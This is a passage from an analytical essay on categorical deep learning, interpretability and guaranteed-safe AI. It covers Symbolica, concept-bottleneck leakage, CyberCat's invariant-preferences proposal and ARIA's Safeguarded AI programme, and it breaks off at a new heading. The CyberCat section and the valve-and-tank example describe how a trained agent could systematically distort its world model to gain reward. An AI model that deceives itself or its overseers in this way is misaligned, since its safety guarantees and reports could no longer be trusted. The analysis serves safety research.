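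Later work has mostly extended the descriptive side. In *Presenting Neural Networks via Coherent Functors*, Pugh, Grundy and colleagues (2026) express dense, sparse and convolutional networks as models of logical theories and treat an architecture as a formal hypothesis about the structure of the data. *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (2026) develops a categorical language for describing and implementing deep learning models.

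### Networks built from logical laws

*Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (Nye, 2025) applies the method to logic, where steps are often irreversible. For example, we can infer Q from "P" and "P implies Q", but we cannot recover those premises from Q.

Nye first writes the logic as a *Lawvere theory*, a category that records each operation by its number of inputs and each law as an equation. Nye then turns every connective, such as "and", into a smooth function with weights, and the laws into equations between the weights. For example, "A and B" must equal "B and A", so the two weights of an "and" gate must be equal, as in the two-pixel layer. Finally, Nye joins the gates into a network whose wiring follows the logical expression. Training should adjust the weights only in ways that keep the equations true.

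The gate for "and" is

AND(x, y) = σ(β × (x + y − 1.5))

where σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the gate switches. With β = 10, two true inputs give 0.993 and one true input gives 0.007.

Nye states two main theorems about logics with finitely many connectives and axioms. The first matches each such logic with a class of networks constructed from it, and this class includes every network that respects the logic in Nye's sense. The second is that these networks can compute only functions that formulas of the logic can define. Nye presents this limit as a fair trade-off for reliability and calls the networks "specialized reasoners".

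The abstract calls violations of logic "mathematically impossible", which is too strong, because Nye's error bounds reach zero only as β grows without limit. For example, the distributive law says that "A and (B or C)" equals "(A and B) or (A and C)". With β = 10 and all three inputs true, Nye's gates give 0.993 for the first and almost exactly 1 for the second. Both would round to "true", so the error is harmless here. Other laws can never hold exactly. "A and (A or B)" should equal A, which requires an output of exactly 1 when A is true, but σ never reaches 1. So no finite weights satisfy all the equations that training is supposed to preserve.

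The demonstration covers only the distributive law on three true-or-false inputs, which makes eight cases. Nye confirms that the two expressions agree in all eight when the weights satisfy the distributive constraint, but that constraint is the requirement that they agree. Nye trains no network on data and leaves scaling to future work. It is also unclear how much such a network could learn, because a network with fixed wiring computes a single formula once its gates match the truth tables.

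### Trained comparisons

Few experiments train a categorically derived network and compare it with a standard one. The clearest is in *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* (Sargsyan, 2026), which tests whether a network that has learned the parts of a task can handle new combinations of them.

The task is to turn a string of letters into a path on a surface. On a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, the letter a stands for one trip around the ring and b for one trip through the hole. Sargsyan's derived network has a small subnetwork for each letter, which generates that letter's piece of the path, and the network joins the pieces end to end. The joining step is not learned, so the path for a combined string is always the path for the first part followed by the path for the second, regardless of the weights or the string's length. In the networks it is compared with,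 the pieces can influence one another, for instance through attention, which transformers use to mix information from different positions.

Sargsyan tested three spaces, each with two letters: the torus, two circles joined at a point, and the Klein bottle, a surface with no inside or outside. The derived networks did 2 to 10 times better than the rivals. The Klein bottle has an extra rule that going around b, then a, then b backwards is equivalent to going around a backwards. Joining pieces cannot capture this rule. Sargsyan added a network that learns to deform one path into the other, which closed a 46% gap in error on the strings where the rule matters.

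Sargsyan also proved that the standard form of attention cannot exactly meet both the requirement to build combined outputs from separate parts and the requirement to respect rules like the one above. A version of the proof has been checked by computer. The proof does not establish how closely a trained transformer can approximate these requirements.

These results are good evidence that built-in structure helps when the designer knows the exact structure of the task. But Sargsyan picked tasks in which joining the right answers for a long string's parts gives the right answer for the whole string, so the derived network starts with much of the solution. Sargsyan motivates the work with arithmetic and with language models that follow commands, and neither fits this pattern as neatly as paths on a torus do.

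A second line of experiments concerns data on graphs. According to *A Functorial Formulation of Neighborhood Aggregating Deep Learning* (2026), Hajij and colleagues built networks from copresheaves, which give each point of a graph its own data space and each link its own map between spaces. These networks outperformed conventional ones where neighbouring points tend to differ, and were less prone to blurring all the points together as layers were added. This gain is useful in a specialised field, but no one seems to have publicly tested a categorically derived model against a leading language model.

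### Symbolica

Symbolica was the main commercial attempt to build such a model. George Morgan, a former Tesla engineer, founded it in 2022. Fortune (2024) reported that Morgan had disagreed with Elon Musk and with Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, over whether deep learning could keep improving through scale alone. Morgan thought models needed a more deliberate design, with structured reasoning built in.

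Morgan's company adopted category theory after starting with a different approach. *Symbolic Machine Learning Startup Hiring Researchers* (Morgan, 2023), a job advertisement, described a laboratory developing an alternative to neural networks by hypergraph rewriting, a technique that applies replacement rules to a web of linked symbols. Baez (2024) later wrote in *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* that Morgan had started the company to improve machine learning with category theory. Its research leads, Bruno Gavranović and Paul Lessard, corrected this in the comments. They explained that the first $2 million had paid for work on symbolic reasoning, that the hypergraph approach had proved unviable, and that the company had turned to categorical deep learning about five months earlier.

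The investor Vinod Khosla liked the new direction, and in April 2024 Symbolica announced a $31 million funding round led by his firm, as Tong reported for Reuters in *Symbolica raises $31 million to develop AI systems to compete with OpenAI*. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond Transformers* (2024) gives $33 million, which includes the seed money. Gavranović and Lessard wrote at the time that the company's engineers had made concrete progress on a text model that, unlike most chatbots, did not generate its output piece by piece.

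The partnership did not last. In February 2025 Baez told the story as a "cautionary tale". Symbolica had hired more category theorists, including Dominic Verity and Neil Ghani, but Morgan still preferred hypergraphs. After continued disagreements, Morgan fired some of the category theorists and had one removed from the office. Another resigned. This is only Baez's side of the story, and he counts many people in the field as friends. Nondisclosure agreements prevent those who left from discussing it in public.

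Symbolica still advertises category-theoretic architectures with "provable invariants of model behavior under all conditions". But the product it offers customers, Agentica, is a tool for building AI agents that runs on other companies' models. An agent built with it writes Python code, runs it and uses the results to decide what to do next. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports a test of Agentica on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Agentica scored 85.28% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 79.03% for the model alone, and the cost per puzzle rose from $3.81 to $6.94. According to Symbolica, Agentica scored 36.08% on the games of the newer ARC-AGI-3, compared with 0.2% for the same model alone.

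These improvements are real, but the first comes from about 350 lines of Python around an ordinary language model, and the second from a similar arrangement. Symbolica links Agentica to category theory through its use of types and composition, which most programming languages also have. On its research page, Symbolica describes a separate categorical architecture for writing programs, and admits that it has not solved the problem and that "success is not guaranteed". It has published no scores for that architecture. With $33 million and a team of specialists, Symbolica has not produced a public test of categorical deep learning, though the failure of one company with divided leadership doesn't refute the approach.

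### The objection from scale

Many AI researchers would have predicted this outcome. They hold that general methods with more data and computing power eventually overtake methods that build in people's understanding of a problem, a view often called the bitter lesson. On this view, forcing a layer into the form [[a, b], [b, a]] saves two weights today, but a rival with a larger computer can train a network that learns the same symmetry, and much else, from examples.

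Defenders reply that the designer of a categorical architecture fixes only the relations between weights. Training on data still sets their values, so these networks can also benefit from more computing power. Convolutional networks succeeded in this way. Gavranović and colleagues add that self-attention also has a symmetry, since it treats its inputs as an unordered collection unless the designer adds information about position. The transformer is therefore a structured architecture too, though its structure assumes very little about the task.

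This reply shows that structure and scale are compatible, but not that adding more structure is worthwhile. In the 2024 discussion on Baez's blog, Gavranović conceded that transformers can learn the right equivariance from data when the structure is a group, but argued that they fail on structured recursion, such as folds over lists and trees, and that categorical designs should help there. That argument was reasonable at the time, but general models have since become good at writing programs, which can perform the recursion exactly. In Symbolica's own agents, the language model proposes a rule as Python code and the Python interpreter runs it, so the network needs no special architecture for the recursion to be exact.

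Even at scale, built-in structure can guarantee a symmetry that a trained network might only approximate. Suppose an unconstrained two-pixel layer has learned the weights [[2, 1.01], [0.99, 2]] from examples. It turns (3, 5) into (11.05, 12.97) and (5, 3) into (13.03, 10.95), so swapping the inputs does not quite swap the outputs. In a deep network the error can be much larger on inputs unlike the training data, and tests on familiar inputs won't reveal it. The tied layer is exactly symmetric on every input, apart from rounding. Someone who needs that guarantee might accept a somewhat weaker model to get it.

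That trade is most attractive where the structure is simple and already known. For example, a model that predicts a molecule's energy should give the same answer when the molecule is rotated, and engineers have libraries for building networks with this property. For a general-purpose assistant, somebody would first have to write down the transformations or laws that its behaviour should respect, and geometry and propositional logic each supply at most a few of these.

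## Whether built-in structure makes a network interpretable or safe

A built-in symmetry can be worth having for its own sake, as in the model that predicts a molecule's energy. The argument for safety is that people can understand a network if it respects a structure they know, and that the network is safer if they can understand it. Both steps need premises beyond the fact that the network respects the structure.

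### Symmetry, modules and meaning

Researchers use "structure" for several kinds of knowledge about a network. We may know a symmetry, meaning how the output changes when the input does. We may know how the network divides into modules and which module feeds which. Or we may know what the numbers inside the network stand for. We can know a symmetry without knowing the modules or what the numbers stand for.

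Knowing a network's symmetry and all its outputs isn't always enough to tell what its hidden numbers mean, as two small networks show. Each takes the brightness of two pixels and has one hidden layer. In network A, the hidden layer copies the inputs and the last layer has the weights [[2, 1], [1, 2]], so the input (3, 5) gives hidden numbers (3, 5) and output (11, 13). In network B, the hidden layer swaps the inputs and the last layer has the weights [[1, 2], [2, 1]], so the same input gives hidden numbers (5, 3) and again the output (11, 13). Both networks respect the swap symmetry exactly, meaning that swapping any layer's two inputs swaps its two outputs, and they give the same output for every input. But the first hidden number is the brightness of the first pixel in A and of the second pixel in B.

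Building a symmetry into a network doesn't determine which calculation the network performs, or whether it uses separate modules for separate steps. Suppose a lender wants its network to give a couple the same score whichever partner comes first on the form. The network could add the two incomes, take the larger one, or take the gap between them. For incomes of 30 and 50, in either order, these calculations give 80, 50 and 20.

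Knowing a network's modules is also not enough to know what its internal values mean. In the recurrent network described earlier, the hidden state went from 4 to 5 to 4.5. We know exactly how each number is computed and which step uses it next, but the wiring doesn't connect 4.5 to anything in the world.

Symmetry can still make the search for an explanation easier. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) studies transformers that learn to classify new items from examples in the prompt. Researchers forced every layer to respect the task's symmetries, such as the freedom to relabel the coordinates, and then extracted the algorithm that the transformer was using. The restriction helped by ruling out some of the many ways a transformer can compute the same function internally, but people still had to work out what the remaining computation was.

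### Interpretation as something added to a model

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* offers the most careful category-theoretic definition of an interpretable model. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) at the quantum computing company Quantinuum separate a model into its structure, which is a diagram of wires and boxes, and its semantics, which assigns a set of possible values to each wire and a function to each box.

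An *interpretation* is a further map, from the model to terms that people understand. The abstract part assigns names to wires and boxes. The concrete part assigns meanings to particular values, and the two parts have to agree. A model is *compositionally interpretable* if every wire and box has a name. Ideally, every value has a meaning too.

One example model predicts how slippery the ground is outside a house. The season determines the rainfall and whether the sprinkler is on. Those two determine how wet the ground is, which determines how slippery it is. The abstract interpretation names one wire "sprinkler", and the concrete interpretation adds that 0 means off and 1 means on. If we erased all the names, the model would make the same predictions, but nobody could tell what its wires represent.

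Tull and colleagues conclude that structure "underlies, but doesn't imply, interpretability". An interpretation is extra data, and the same type of network can have one in one application but not in another. Decision trees and linear models are usually considered interpretable because their users already know what each variable means. A transformer can also be drawn as a diagram, but its attention heads have no predefined meanings.

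This definition leaves it to the user to decide which terms are understandable. Taken literally, it would let someone label every box "a mathematical function" and declare the model interpretable. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by requiring an explanation to contain enough detail to rebuild what each part does, up to a chosen error. If every part's explanation meets this requirement, a reader can combine them into an explanation of the whole model.

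A known wiring gives some guarantees whatever functions the boxes contain. If no path leads from one wire to another, the first cannot influence the second. Tull and colleagues give the example of a language model with a separate wire for each person in a story. After "Alice hired Bob and then spoke to Claire", the final state of Bob's wire cannot depend on Claire's. The same reasoning could be used for safety. If no path leads from the text of a web page to an agent's permissions, nothing written on the page can change them. In an ordinary fully connected network, every input has a path to every output, so the wiring gives no such guarantee.

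They also propose a stronger kind of explanation, in which known equations between named parts together prove that the model must give a certain output. They say nobody has yet shown that this can work in practice.

Even a complete interpretation describes only the model. Tull and colleagues imagine a model that correctly estimates a person's risk of a stroke at 15% from age, profession, exercise habits and body mass index. Knowing how much each input contributed does not tell the person what to change, because exercising more also changes body mass index, and the model has not learned what happens when people intervene.

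### A trained model with named parts

In *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, Duneau (2025) trained models of this kind and tried to interpret one. Each word has its own learned component, and a text's grammar determines how the components join. The models read short stories such as "Alice moved to the park. Alice grabbed the milk." and answered yes-or-no questions about where people were. On the tasks with longer stories and with synonyms, they scored about 90 to 97% in training and 70 to 80% in tests.

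Duneau compared fragments cut from the diagram of one model, made of small quantum circuits, to find out why it did worse on longer stories. The model responded to where somebody had moved but was poor at registering who. It had learned to answer something closer to "Is somebody in the park?" than "Is Andrew in the park?". It therefore tended to answer yes wrongly when someone other than Andrew was there, and longer stories contain more such people.

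This is good evidence, though from a very small model, that a known division into parts helps people find a fault. It also shows that a component's name can mislead. One component was called "Andrew" and was wired where the grammar put it, but the trained model made too little use of who Andrew was. Anyone relying on the labelled diagram would have expected correct answers. Duneau attributes much of the failure to the limited data and small scale, but larger models would still need to be checked for the same fault.

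### Interpretability as four symmetries

In January 2026, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed defining interpretability through symmetries. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, they argue that existing definitions do not specify how to test for interpretability or design for it. They hypothesise that four conditions are enough, and they call a model interpretable for a given user if it meets all four.

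*Inference equivariance* requires that the user can predict the model's output. For every input, translating the input into familiar terms and reasoning from there must give the same result as running the model and translating its output. Barbiero and colleagues point out that this isn't sufficient, since a user may predict outputs without understanding how they arise. It is also hard to check. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is too many to test. They wrongly say this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

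*Information invariance* makes the check smaller. The model must compress its input X into a summary Z that keeps everything relevant to the answer Y and discards the rest. In symbols,

I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X)

where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. If Z consists of three yes-or-no facts, the user has only eight cases to check.

*Concept-closure invariance* requires that a term still refer to the same objects after it is translated between the model's vocabulary and the user's. Translating "black" as the French "noir" passes because both words cover the same things, but translating it as "un" fails.

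The remaining condition, *structural invariance*, requires the model to belong to a class that the user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a student can only think in weighted sums. In any weighted sum, the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0) add up to the same total as the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the first two cannot both be high while the other two are both low, as this function requires. The function is therefore uninterpretable to this student, but a researcher who can also think in functions with a bend in them can interpret it.

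These symmetries differ from those that categorical architectures build in. Inference equivariance has the same algebraic form as the swap symmetry, but its transformation is a translation into a person's terms, which no constraint on how pixels move can provide. Networks A and B above have an exact swap symmetry but would still have to pass all four tests separately. The proposal treats meaning as a separate condition, which supports the view that other kinds of structure do not supply it.

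The definition is also hard for capable systems to meet. Someone who could predict every move of a chess program could play as well as the program. Users might still want a system they can predict because it works faster than they do, but an AI system that can do what its users cannot will fail the prediction test unless they relax the test.

Barbiero and colleagues did not check any trained model against the four conditions. Their examples are a tiny probability table, a few coloured objects and the yes-or-no function above, and they end by asking other researchers for "systematic formal validation". An earlier paper by most of the same group, *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), came with an open-source library for building models from named concepts, which makes such tests easier to set up. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) develops the related design rule that a prediction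 should change only when some concept shared with the user changes. For example, an apple is just as round upside down, so a model that relies on roundness should make the same prediction for both views.

### Named variables that carry more than their names

Researchers have run experiments on one family of models that Barbiero and colleagues recommend, called *concept bottleneck models*. These models first predict concepts that people have labelled, then use only those predictions to reach an answer. Barbiero and colleagues say that these models, by construction, meet the condition on meaning.

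In practice, a trained network can pass hidden information through the concepts it was built to report, a problem called leakage. Suppose a network reports whether a tumour is large as a number between 0 and 1. Training may lead it to give 0.90 for a large tumour in an older patient and 0.95 for one in a younger patient. A doctor reads both as "large", but the next layer can use the difference to recover the patient's age. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses leakage and some attempts to fix it. One is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on, which would remove the hidden age in this example.

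*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best possible with the true concepts alone. If the true concepts allow 80% accuracy and the model reaches 86%, the extra six points must come from other information. The paper also reports that leakage falls when designers restrict which concepts may feed which conclusions. Known connections can therefore help concepts keep their intended meanings, provided that someone has chosen the concepts and labelled the data. If leakage remains, a person who corrects a concept by hand can make the answer worse, because the correction removes the leaked information.

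### Interpreting ordinary networks after training

The main alternative is mechanistic interpretability, which studies an ordinary network after it has been trained. It can be applied to the systems people already use, most of which were not designed to be readable.

Interpretability researchers have largely stopped relying on a network's official modules, such as its layers. Gauderis and colleagues note that a meaningful computation can span several layers, and that engineers can often merge or split layers without changing the result. Newer methods therefore divide the network differently. For example, a *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a layer's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary, and a *transcoder* uses such features to imitate what a layer computes. According to a post by the company Apolo, researchers at EleutherAI showed in January 2025 that transcoders were much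 easier to interpret, and Anthropic then used them to trace computations in its Claude models. The post also reports a January 2026 result that individual neurons are about as sparse as autoencoder features on many tasks, so a network may already have some usable structure without a new dictionary.

The explanations may be arbitrary, which is a serious weakness. Gauderis and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that any explanation can be made to fit any network if analysts may use arbitrarily complicated translations between the two. Analysts therefore have to restrict the translations, usually to linear ones, and hope that the restriction suits the network.

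Gauderis and colleagues suggest searching for the shortest faithful description of a network. They divide its length into the description of the parts and their wiring, and the explanation of those parts to a person. Compressing a network shortens the description but can lengthen the explanation, because a mathematically simple part need not match any human idea. They hope that the two usually shrink together, but call this a conjecture. Their paper is theoretical and leaves the automated search to later work.

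Designers who build in structure avoid some of this arbitrariness because they fix the names before training. When leakage brings part of it back, they need the same tools as everyone else. On present evidence, built-in structure and testing after training work best together. Duneau's architecture supplied the fragments, and tests of the trained model revealed what they did.

### From understanding to safety

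A system can be dangerous even if people understand it completely. An air conditioner's thermostat is easy to understand, but if it is wired to a heater, it will turn the heater on when the room gets hot and overheat it. Understanding the thermostat helps only if someone uses that knowledge to notice the fault and can change the wiring.

This step often fails in practice. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes growing concern that much interpretability research has had no practical effect, and proposes judging it by whether its findings lead to decisions and interventions outside the field. Duneau's result is promising by that standard because it identifies the stories on which the model will fail. However, nobody has yet used such a result to prevent harm from a deployed system.

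A system can sometimes be made safe without being understood, as a fuse protects a house whatever the appliances are doing. Some researchers therefore want to derive guarantees about a network's behaviour directly from its structure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) finds that most attempts at safety by design either avoid neural networks or depart far from how leading models are usually trained. The CyberCat Institute proposed keeping the network but changing its architecture.

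### Invariant preferences

*Learning with Invariant Preferences* appeared on the CyberCat Institute's blog in the spring of 2024, a few weeks after Gavranović and colleagues published their theory of architectures. It proposes networks that act on preferences chosen by their designer, with a mathematical proof in advance that they will do so "no matter what" they learn. This approach would be a first line of defence, alongside supervision and interpretation of the finished system.

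The argument has four premises. First, any AI system whose outputs reach the world is an agent, even a chatbot that only answers questions. Second, an agent can have preferences without having intentions. It only needs to select actions that bring about some states of the world and avoid others, and a designer can impose this from outside, as with a thermostat. Third, the theory of Gavranović and colleagues lets designers fix features of a network's behaviour before training. Fourth, preferences are among these features. The post leaves it to others to decide which states of the world are good.

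Only the last premise is new, and the institute did not prove it. The difficulty shows up when we write it down. A symmetry such as f(g·x) = g·f(x) mentions only the network's inputs and outputs. A preference concerns what happens next. If the world is in state s, the network sees x(s) and acts, and the world responds according to some rule W, then the designer wants

W(s, f(x(s))) to be a good state

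for every s and every setting of the network's weights. W is a fact about the world, and no choice of weights or wiring determines it.

The post proposes starting with a different gap, the one between preference, which actions optimise, and loss, which training optimises. A loss is usually an average over examples, so a network can have a very low loss and still choose disastrously in one case out of a thousand. The institute points to softmax, a standard function that turns scores into probabilities, as an existing link between preference and loss. Suppose a safe action scores 2 and a harmful one scores 0. Softmax gives the safe action a probability of 88%. Doubling both scores raises this to 98%, but no finite scores take it to 100%, so softmax can't provide the guarantee that the proposal needs.

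The post also hints that preferences should be *coalgebras*, which reverse the arrows of an algebra and describe how a system produces outputs, as in a Moore machine. This may be the right way to describe preferences, but it does not identify which networks would have the property.

The institute warned that an agent with incomplete information can act only on its own model of the world, so its preferences protect people only as far as that model is accurate. The agent might also deceive itself systematically for long-term gain, "as many humans do". The author preferred agents to learn their world models by reinforcement learning, with proofs of accuracy, rather than have people build the models by hand, as David Dalrymple's programme at ARIA intended. The author took some comfort from methods that separate exploring the world from pursuing rewards. This separation gives an agent less incentive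 to distort its model for reward, but it doesn't make the model accurate about situations the agent never explored.

The institute does not seem to have carried out the project. The post pitched research that the institute had no funding to do. A year later, *What Is the CyberCat Institute?* (CyberCat Institute, 2025) listed compositional machine learning and mechanism design among the technologies the institute was developing, but did not mention invariant preferences. The institute's index of posts has three entries under AI safety. One is the original pitch, and neither of the others is a follow-up to it. Later posts on the institute's home page are about reinforcement learning, economic models and a programming language for optics.

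### A valve and a tank

A small example separates what an architecture can guarantee from what it cannot. A network controls a valve that lets water into a tank. The tank holds 10 units and a drain lets water out. If the valve is open by an amount v, then v units flow in at each step, so

next level = level + v − outflow.

The designer wants to keep v at or below 0.8 and can easily build this in by having the last layer compute v = 0.8 × σ(z), where z is the output of the rest of the network and σ, as in Nye's gates, stays between 0 and 1. No data, reward or training error can then push the valve beyond 0.8.

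The designer also wants the tank never to overflow. In the world model, 1.0 unit drains at each step. At most 0.8 comes in, so the level must fall by at least 0.2 each step until the tank is empty. The designer therefore has a valid proof that the tank won't overflow.

Now suppose the drain is partly blocked and only 0.5 gets out per step. With the valve at 0.8, the level rises by 0.3 a step. Starting from 7, it reaches 10 after ten steps and spills over on the eleventh. The valve's guarantee held throughout and the proof's algebra is correct, but the proof relied on a false premise about the drain.

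The example also shows how self-deception could arise without any intention to deceive. Suppose the network learns its own estimate of the outflow, and training rewards it for moving water but penalises it for the overflows it predicts. If the estimate rises from 0.5 to 1.0, the network no longer predicts overflows and can keep the valve open. Training will therefore favour the wrong estimate unless something else ties it to measurements.

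A better architecture can help. Suppose a trustworthy sensor reports the level, and the last layer computes

v = min(0.8, 10 − level) × σ(z).

The valve now never lets in more than the remaining space, so the tank cannot overflow even if the drain is completely blocked. With an outflow of 0.5 and a network that always outputs the maximum, the level climbs from 7 to 9.4, then settles at 9.5. The designer no longer needs to know the outflow, but the guarantee now depends on the sensor. If the sensor reads one unit too low, the formula allows the water to rise towards 10.5, and the tank overflows. The guarantee also assumes that nothing else fills the tank.

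Control engineers have long used this idea under the name "barrier functions", which limit a controller's actions so that a system stays within a safe set. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) notes that the guarantees from barrier functions also weaken when assumptions about the environment fail while the system is running.

Recent work outside category theory comes closer to what the institute wanted. In *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks*, Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2026) build learned models of physical systems whose structure guarantees that the modelled state stays in a safe region for a stated set of inputs. The method also yields a margin of robustness. In the tank's original design, the comparable margin is 0.2, the difference between the assumed outflow and the largest inflow. The blocked drain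 made the assumed outflow wrong by 0.5, more than twice that margin.

An example from aviation offers an even stricter but narrower guarantee. Two collision-avoidance systems use large tables that list the advice to give in each situation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) replaces most of each table with a small neural network and keeps a lookup table for the cases the network gets wrong. The networks cover 99.65% and 97.77% of cases, and the combined systems take up about 5 and 223 megabytes, down from 4 gigabytes. They reproduce the original advice without error in every listed situation, but this doesn't show that the advice prevents collisions. The method also works only where engineers can list every case in advance.

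### What would be convincing

A convincing demonstration of invariant preferences could start from a harder version of the tank example, in which several tanks feed one another through long pipes and water reaches the next tank many steps after a valve releases it. A separate limit on each valve would either fail or keep the valves nearly shut. The network should receive the level of each tank from sensors with a known maximum error. If it had to learn to read the levels from a camera, some settings of its weights would misread them, and no proof could cover every setting.

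Before any training, the designers would publish the preference that no tank overflow, the architecture, and a computer-checked proof that the architecture prevents overflows for all possible weights. They would also list the conditions the proof needs, such as the range of outflows and the sensor error. A second team would then train many copies on real equipment, rewarding some of them for overflows. If any tank overflowed while the conditions held, the claim would be false. The second team would next break the conditions one at a time, by blocking a drain or shifting a sensor, and measure how much warning the operators got.

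The same team should also train an ordinary network and filter its output with a conventional barrier function, using the same sensors and the same knowledge of the pipes. If this system also prevented every overflow, the categorical architecture would be preferable only if it moved more water under the same guarantee or came with a proof that engineers could extend to another tank without starting again.

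## World models for verification and the Safeguarded AI programme

In the tank example, the designer could build the valve's limit into the network, but the proof that the tank wouldn't overflow also needed a premise about the drain. Another group of researchers starts with premises like this one, which they use to describe an AI system's surroundings in a *world model*. They then check the system's behaviour against that description, so the network's design matters much less.

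### The argument for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave this family of approaches its name. Their argument rests on four premises:

- Tests can reveal dangerous behaviour, but they cannot rule it out.
- People, probably with help from AI, can build a world model that covers every effect of the AI system relevant to safety. Where they are unsure, the model can allow more outcomes than could really happen.
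- People can write a *specification*, a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, that reflects the risks society is willing to take.
- A *verifier* can produce evidence, such as a proof or a bound on a probability, that the AI system meets the specification in the world model.

A world model, a specification and a verifier together yield a quantitative guarantee, which testing alone cannot provide. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. They add that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that engineers with better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison shows that theory can be very valuable, but a bridge's designers know its loads much better than anyone knows what people will ask of a general-purpose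 AI.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where none is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. At level 1 the model is a trained simulator that nobody can interpret. At level 3 human experts have audited the whole model. At level 4 somebody has proved that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics, so anything those laws allow can also happen in the model. People are too complicated to model in a way that is both accurate and interpretable, so the modellers would list a range of things a person might do and require the verifier to check every one.

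Verification does not require knowing how developers produced the AI system or how it works. Any system is acceptable if its behaviour passes the check. This makes the approach attractive for systems that nobody can interpret, and it means the argument does not rely on any claim about learning.

### A bound on harm

Dalrymple's original thesis for Safeguarded AI, his programme at the British funding agency ARIA, gives an example of a specification. It limits the probability that the AI system harms someone who would have been unharmed if the system had done nothing. In symbols,

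P(harm if the AI acts, and no harm if it does nothing) ≤ p

where p is the accepted risk. Both halves refer to the same future, with the same weather and the same accidents, so the verifier has to run the model twice for each future and compare the results.

Suppose an AI system controls a flood gate, and the world model contains 1,000 equally likely futures. If the system does nothing, a house floods in 10 of them. If the system acts, the house floods in 8, including 3 in which it would otherwise have stayed dry. Acting reduces the number of floods, but the specification counts only the 3 that the system causes, a probability of 0.3%. With p set at 0.1%, the verifier would reject the action. The people who write the specification have to settle the moral question of whether the system may cause some harms to prevent others.

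Some unknowns have no agreed probability. This is called Knightian uncertainty, as opposed to Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities. Suppose the risk is 0.3% when residents keep the drains clear and 0.6% when they don't. If nobody can say how likely residents are to keep them clear, the verifier must use 0.6%.

The modellers also have to define "doing nothing" carefully. If an AI system already runs a power grid, it might cause a blackout in every future by stopping work. Under the formula, no blackout would then count as the system's fault, however badly it ran the grid, because the blackout would have happened anyway. The modellers would have to choose another baseline, such as handing the grid over to a simple backup controller.

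### Why one framework for many kinds of model

A model of a power grid needs several kinds of mathematics. Differential equations describe how voltage changes over time. A Markov process can describe demand, with the current state fixing the probabilities of the next one. A hybrid automaton suits a circuit breaker because it changes smoothly within a mode and jumps between modes. A modeller might use a Petri net for repair crews and spare parts, with tokens that stand for resources and moves that use up some tokens and create others.

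These models affect one another, and so do models from different fields. In Dalrymple's example, a lockdown changes the demand for electricity, and research on a vaccine changes the epidemic. Dalrymple therefore wanted a language in which experts and AI systems could define their own kinds of things and still combine their models, rather than a fixed list of the kinds of things in the world. In support, he cited the bitter lesson, the argument that people should build in only general methods for finding complexity.

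Ammann now calls using category theory for this purpose a bet. She argues that Petri nets, circuits, hybrid automata and the syntax trees of programs are all diagrams in the categorical sense, meaning objects related by definite rules, so one framework can accommodate them all. She compares the aim's most ambitious version with Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the mathematical basis of most modern databases.

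The fact that these are all diagrams is a weak reason by itself, since a general-purpose programming language can hold all these models too. The framework needs to tell users which conclusions about the parts remain true once the parts are joined, and how a detailed model relates to a simpler one. Matteo Capucci, who works on the programme, wrote in a comment on *Safeguarded AI Meeting* that much of the work combines existing methods, and that the innovation lies mostly in "doing all of it at once".

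### The double operadic theory of systems

The programme's main candidate for the common framework is the double operadic theory of systems, or DOTS. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, do not try to define what a system is. They ask the people who study each kind of system to supply a few ingredients:

- the systems themselves;
- their interfaces;
- the *interactions*, or patterns for connecting interfaces;
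- the *maps*, or ways of comparing one system with another.

Earlier categorical theories were good at either connecting systems or comparing them. DOTS uses a *double category*, which has one kind of arrow for connecting interfaces and another for comparing them. A square with two arrows of each kind records that a connection and a comparison are compatible. If we have maps between the parts and the right squares between the connections, we can construct a map between the joined systems.

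Maps are useful for safety because they express many different facts. A map from a detailed system to a simple one can show that the simple one is a fair summary. A map into a system can pick out part of its behaviour. For example, a map from a clock that counts 0, 1, 2 and so on to the room in the thermostat example assigns a temperature to each step, following the room's update rule, so it is one possible history of the room. A map from a system that never changes picks out a steady state. Certain proofs of stability are also maps, and Capucci and Myers use them in the proof rules that the next section explains.

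Libkind and Myers cover three broad ways of joining systems:

| How systems join | Examples |
|---|---|
| Outputs feed inputs, through lenses | Moore machines, differential equations, Markov decision processes with partial observation |
| Parts overlap, by gluing | Petri nets, causal loop diagrams, stock-flow diagrams (accumulating quantities and the flows between them) |
| Systems share variables | the behavioural approach to control theory, parts of classical mechanics |

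They call each general recipe for building such theories a *doctrine*. The recipes also give translations between theories, and these translations respect joining. A modeller who wants to connect a Petri net to a differential equation needs one, such as the standard rule about reaction rates that turns a Petri net into differential equations. Even with a common framework, somebody still has to choose the translation and justify it for the system being modelled.

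### A factory and a clinic

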